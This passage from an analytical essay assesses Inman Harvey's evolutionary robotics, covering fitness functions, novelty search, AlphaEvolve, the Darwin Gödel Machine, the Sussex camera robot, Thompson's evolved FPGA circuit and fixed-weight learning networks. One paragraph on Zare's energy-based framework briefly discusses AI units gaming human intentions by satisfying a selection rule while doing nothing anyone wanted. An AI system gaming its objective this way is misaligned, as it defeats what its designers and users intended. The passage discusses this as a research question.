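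Robot designers usually do have a specification, so this conclusion is uncomfortable for Harvey. Toffoli considers evolving a camera. Rewarding only a working camera would give selection nothing to act on for a very long time. The score would have to reward the right intermediate steps in the right order, and an engineer who knew those steps would already know much of how to build a camera. SAGA's sequence of tasks raises the same difficulty, because someone has to choose tasks that lead towards the intended result. Harvey accepts part of this in a later position paper, *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*, where he writes that artificial evolution needs a fitness function for every individual in every generation, so a human (or a bird or plant) has to be involved in the evaluation.

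### Optimality in biology

Biologists disagree about how well the language of optimisation describes natural evolution. John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1978 on the grounds that they don't test whether animals are optimal. A biologist might assume that selection has favoured birds that bring food to the nest quickly, and calculate how much a bird should carry on each trip given the flight distance. If real birds carry less, the biologist concludes that the model has left out a constraint or that selection favoured something else.

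Critics reply that one can rescue any such model by changing its assumptions. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* raises the problem of specifying what evolution is supposed to have optimised in the brain. François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer. Georgia Tech's *Jacob (1977): Evolution and Tinkering* explains that this tinkerer can't start over and has to work with inherited parts. This resembles Harvey's picture of a species moving on from wherever it is.

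A process that never starts over can still produce very good designs. Harvey writes in the 2005 essay that one can see a dolphin's smooth curves as a near-optimal shape for swimming. He objects to describing evolution as a particular kind of search, and biologists' optimality models don't assume that kind of search.

### Search without a fixed goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took the case against objectives further than Harvey did. Their method, novelty search, ignores progress towards the goal and rewards individuals for behaving differently from earlier ones. A simulated robot in a maze, for example, can earn a reward by ending up somewhere few earlier robots reached. If robots are instead rewarded for getting close to the exit, one may score well by entering a dead end next to it, and its descendants then stay there. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once enough robots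 have visited it. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, reports that novelty search consistently beat objective-driven search on such deceptive mazes.

The result supports Harvey's view that a fixed target can be a poor guide. However, the program still selects for a score, though the score's meaning changes as the population explores. The experimenter also decides which differences in behaviour count, and in a maze the final position is a helpful choice.

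Zare wants to do without rewards. In his theoretical framework, computing units compete for a limited supply of energy and persist or dissolve. He argues that this makes it impossible for them to game human intentions, but concedes that the energy rule is a designed selection criterion. Units could satisfy it while doing nothing anyone wanted, and the designer would then have to change the rule, much as Harvey's designer had to change the score for the spinning robots.

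Evolutionary search has become more powerful by using language models to propose mutations. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a model suggests changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the result, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. The problem was fixed and had an exact score, so the result supports the view that artificial evolution is a good optimiser.

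The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to what Harvey had in mind. It evolves coding agents that modify their own programs, so each new agent starts from an earlier one and its program can grow. The best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The system kept an archive of earlier agents, including mediocre ones, as possible parents, and did worse when it could build only on the latest agent. These results support Harvey's case for adapting incrementally and for keeping designs that aren't the best so far. However, the archive preserves a variety that SAGA's converged populations lack, and an agent's benchmark score still affected its chance of becoming a parent.

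## Experiments with evolved robots and circuits

By the time Harvey wrote the 1997 paper, the Sussex group had evolved controllers for a real robot and a working circuit on a real chip. Both experiments used his ideas about converged populations.

### A robot that approaches triangles

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a robot that steered by camera. As far as they knew, nobody had evolved visually guided behaviour in the real world before. The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across, hanging from an overhead frame. Its network sent commands to two imaginary wheels, and a separate computer converted these into movements along the frame. The network received only the brightness of three circular patches of the camera image. The sizes and positions of the patches evolved along with the network's wiring.

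The population had 30 members. Each robot had four trials of about 25 seconds, starting in the same corner but facing different ways, and only its worst trial counted. A generation took about an hour and a half.

The robots' first task was to approach a strip of white paper 150 cm wide on a dark wall. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then watched the robots in a random population, picked one whose movements changed when the paper came into view, and filled a new population with copies of it. In two runs from this new population, robots that reached the paper appeared within ten generations. This fits Harvey's view that a converged population can still evolve, but the researchers had done some of the selection by eye, which alone could explain the faster progress.

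Next they replaced the strip with one only 22 cm wide, starting from the twelfth generation of the first task. The robot that had been best with the wide strip did very badly, but others in the population did better, which is a reason to keep the whole population and not just the best robot. Six generations later, one controller could find the strip from random starting positions, even when the researchers moved it or changed its shape. A comparison run that began with the narrow strip took 15 generations, against 18 in total for the staged run, but its controllers were less general and did much worse in these tests. Harvey and colleagues warn that they had too few runs to draw statistical conclusions.

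The successful controller turned the robot on the spot until white paper appeared in one patch, then drove it forward while that patch stayed bright. It could also follow a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around, although no robot had encountered a moving target during evolution. Part of its turning depended on a software error, which had disabled the touch sensors and left one of their input units producing random noise. Other controllers were less robust. Some chased reflections on the walls when started from new positions, and those that evolved in daylight did badly at night under artificial light.

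In the last task, the robot had to approach a white triangle and avoid a rectangle of the same width and height. After about 15 more generations, roughly a day of running time, some robots went to the triangle from all four starting positions. The best controller used two patches, and its behaviour was roughly as follows:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | Dark | Turn |
| Bright | Dark | Turn |
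| Bright | Bright | Turn |
| Dark | Bright | Drive straight |

The robot often headed for an edge of the rectangle at first, but as it got closer, both patches became bright and it turned away towards the triangle. Both patches could also become bright close to the triangle, but because of the triangle's shape and the layout of the patches, a slight turn was enough to darken patch 1 again, and the robot continued almost straight.

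This experiment shows that a robot can do something that looks like recognising a shape without a map of the room or a stored picture of a triangle. It doesn't show that animals recognise shapes this way, or that the method would work in a cluttered office, since the robot only had to distinguish two pieces of paper on one wall.

The experiment also supports Brooks's case against world models better than Harvey's case against computation. The table above is an ordinary logical rule: drive straight if patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is not, and otherwise turn. Durations affect the robot's path through the room, but they hardly matter to this rule. The network also lacked the variety of delays that Harvey had called for in 1992, since every connection had the same delay. It is also hard to tell whether the network contains representations. Cliff and Noble, in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple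 Visual Machines*, note that representations are difficult to identify in evolved vision systems because there is no operational definition of them.

### Thompson's tone-detecting circuit

Timing matters much more in the circuit that Harvey cites in the 1997 paper. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson describes evolving it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with components that software can reconnect. He used 10 × 10 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell could perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its neighbours. A genotype of 1,800 bits encoded the settings for all 100 cells.

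The circuit had to distinguish two tones, one of 1,000 cycles a second and one of 10,000, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock to time the cycles, which would have made the task easy. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while the cycles last a tenth of a millisecond or more, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from very fast parts.

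Thompson tested each of the 50 circuits in the population on the real chip for five seconds, playing ten half-second bursts of two tones in random order. The score was the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. His earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Their failure illustrates Toffoli's point that a score has to reward intermediate steps.

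The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find out which mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A diagram of logic gates therefore can't fully explain the circuit, even though the chip's makers designed it for digital logic. The explanation also has to include how the parts behave physically over time, as Harvey would expect.

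Discover magazine reports Harvey's view that people can't analyse how evolved robots work. Thompson's circuit fits this view better than the camera robot does, because Harvey and his colleagues explained the robot's network in detail. But Thompson could still identify which of his circuit's cells mattered, though he didn't know exactly how they interacted.

The circuit is limited evidence about cognition because it assigns each input to one of two outputs, the kind of job that Harvey grants in his abstract computational devices can do. It has no body, and its output does not affect its next input. It shows that a system can measure time without a clock, but a clocked circuit could do the same job.

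The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked perfectly across the temperature range of about 10°C that had occurred during evolution, but faltered when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The original run had needed thousands of generations, so this is good evidence for Harvey's advice to adapt an existing population.

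The original run is weaker evidence that evolution is not optimisation. Thompson describes his algorithm as basically conventional. It started from random genotypes of fixed length and worked on one fixed task, which is what Harvey calls optimisation. The main adjustment was a mutation rate of 2.7 bits per genotype, which Thompson chose using SAGA and a little experimentation. He also kept the top scorer unchanged in every generation, although he, Harvey and Husbands had earlier warned against doing this on noisy hardware.

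The population nevertheless behaved as SAGA describes. According to Thompson, it had converged before fitness began to rise. Harvey and Thompson analysed the run in a 1996 companion paper, *Through the Labyrinth Evolution Finds a Way*, and reported neutral drift, in which genotypes keep changing while fitness stays level. So useful search can continue after a population converges, even in a run that looks like ordinary optimisation.

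### Simulation and the cost of testing

Thompson could run 5,000 generations because each test took only five seconds. The camera robot needed an hour and a half per generation, so 5,000 generations would have taken more than ten months. Researchers usually avoid such long runs by using simulation, and the Sussex group had begun that way in the round-room experiments described earlier. But simulating what a robot sees takes much more computation as its surroundings become more complicated. Tests on the real camera robot took less than ten times as long as those early simulations, and a more cluttered room would not have slowed them down.

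A simulation also leaves things out. If Thompson had simulated his chip as a set of ideal logic gates, the simulation would have lacked the stray interactions between cells, and his circuit could not have evolved. A controller can also come to depend on a feature of the simulation that the real world lacks. *Noise and the Reality Gap*, a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, takes its title from this mismatch between simulation and reality.

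Even the camera robot was partly a simulation. Its software imitated momentum when the robot moved along the frame but not when it turned, and the researchers traced noisy spinning in early populations to this difference. They had not tried moving an evolved controller to a free-running robot with real wheels, and thought differences between the two robots would probably cause problems.

### Learning with fixed weights

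Most neural networks learn by changing the weights of their connections. Harvey and his colleagues asked whether a network could learn while its weights stayed fixed. This is possible in principle because a CTRNN can store information in its activity, as the self-connected unit described earlier did. If such a unit influences a robot's motors, the robot's past can change how it later responds to the same input.

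Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, evolved fixed-weight networks of this kind to control learning robots. Unlike Brian Yamauchi and Beer in earlier work, they needed neither separate hand-designed modules for particular behaviours nor an outside signal to indicate when the network had done well. The same network combined learned behaviour with immediate reactions.

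In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks* (2008), Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer extended the approach with networks that had to associate a temperature with food, again without any change in weights. In one version of the task, the temperature came from a small set of values. In the other, it could lie anywhere in a range, so remembering one of a few options was no longer enough.

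These experiments support Harvey's view that learning doesn't need a separate mechanism that rewrites the network. They give less support to his claim that cognition is not computation, because an ordinary computer program can learn in a similar way. Its code stays fixed while the values in its memory change and affect what it does next.

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food and relearn this when the rule reversed. The simplest successful networks had three neurons. The researchers recorded the activity of one of these networks after each smell and each reward or punishment, and found that the results fell into distinct clusters. They could summarise the network's normal behaviour as a finite state machine, a standard computational model with a list of states and rules for moving between them. They stressed that this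 summary was not equivalent to the network's full dynamics, but it does describe how the agent solved the task. A short list of states would be less suitable for a network that has to remember any temperature in a continuous range.

Fixed weights also have practical limits. *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers* compared CTRNNs with networks whose connections could change during a robot's life. They did about equally well on two tasks involving learning and unpredictable changes. But the networks with changeable connections did significantly better when the robot had to readjust the link between its sensors and motors after evolution. These experiments don't show that animals learn with fixed connections, and the connections between real nerve cells do change.

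### Two descriptions of one agent

Randall Beer and Paul Williams (2015) examined more directly whether dynamical and information-processing accounts exclude each other. They evolved simulated agents that watched two objects fall, one after the other. Each agent had to catch the second object if it was smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so the agent had to retain something about the first object's size after that object was gone.

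Their dynamical analysis followed the activity of the agent's neurons. At any moment there are one or more attractors, stable states in which the activity could settle if the input stayed constant. The attractors change as the object falls because the input changes. Early in the second fall there was only one attractor, and the activity headed towards it whatever the sizes of the objects. Later there were two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance, and the first object's size affected which one the activity approached.

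The other analysis used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if the first object is equally likely to have any of four sizes, identifying its size takes 2 bits. A neuron whose activity reveals only whether the object was one of the two larger sizes carries 1 bit. Beer and Williams used this measure to trace the location of information about the first object at each moment. One neuron carried the most information about the objects' relative sizes at about the time the activity leading to a catch differed most from the activity leading to avoidance.

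The dynamical and information-theoretic accounts are compatible. The dynamical one can follow a single trial, whereas mutual information has to be calculated across many trials. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and thinks researchers should ask what each explains instead of which is right. *Counting with Cilia*, a paper on cognition in very simple organisms, builds on this conclusion.

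But information in this statistical sense is not the same as computation. A neuron can carry information about an object even if the rest of the network never uses that information. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* measured predictive information, roughly how much a system's past reveals about its future, in networks evolved for a similar task of comparing objects. Random networks that couldn't do the task had similar amounts. So Beer and Williams didn't prove that their agents compute, but they did show that a good dynamical explanation doesn't rule out a useful account in terms of information. Harvey needs more than such an explanation to conclude that cognition is not computation.

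### Robots run by large trained models

In the 2005 essay, Harvey called the computational approach "simply inappropriate for building autonomous robots". As a claim about what works, this is hard to defend now that large trained models run robots. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) described SayCan, in which a language model directed a real robot in a kitchen by choosing which of the robot's pretrained skills to use next. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, introduced in 2025, turn camera images and instructions into movements. In demonstrations, robots running these models folded origami and packed snacks into bags.

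Such a model computes in Harvey's sense, because it produces its output by a fixed procedure, however fast the computer runs. The results are limited, since SayCan's language model only selected skills the robot already had, and a demonstration doesn't show how reliably a robot works. But the tasks are already much harder than approaching a piece of paper on a wall.

Harvey could say that these robots are tools and not autonomous because people choose their tasks, but people also chose the triangle as the Sussex robot's target. If that robot counts as autonomous because it steered itself once the trial began, then so does a robot that packs a bag without a human operator.

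Harvey could also point out that he now credits the cybernetic tradition with making deep learning possible, so the success of trained networks is partly a success for his side. That is historically fair, and these networks do differ from the hand-built world models that Brooks attacked. But it doesn't defend the 1997 abstract, where he explicitly treats neural networks used as input/output devices as computational and claims that cognition requires something else.

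A better reply is that a trained network connected to a body is itself a dynamical system. Its commands affect what the camera sees next, and their timing matters.

But the reply removes most of the content from Harvey's claim. A robot with a perception module, a world model and a planner also moves around and senses the results, so it is part of a dynamical system too. If every robot with a computer inside it qualifies, designers can no longer use the claim that robots need dynamical systems to decide what to put between the sensors and the motors. Beer makes a similar point in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, where he calls the bare mathematical idea "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything".

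*ISEED*, a design for humanoid robots, is more specific about how the controller should be organised. It treats cognition as many connected loops running at different speeds, with fast ones for immediate movement and slower ones that build up experience. Harvey could similarly insist that durations matter inside the controller, as they do in a CTRNN. That would exclude a network that works step by step and only has to deliver its commands on time. This may still be a sensible design preference, but capable robots already run on such networks, so it is not a requirement for building them.
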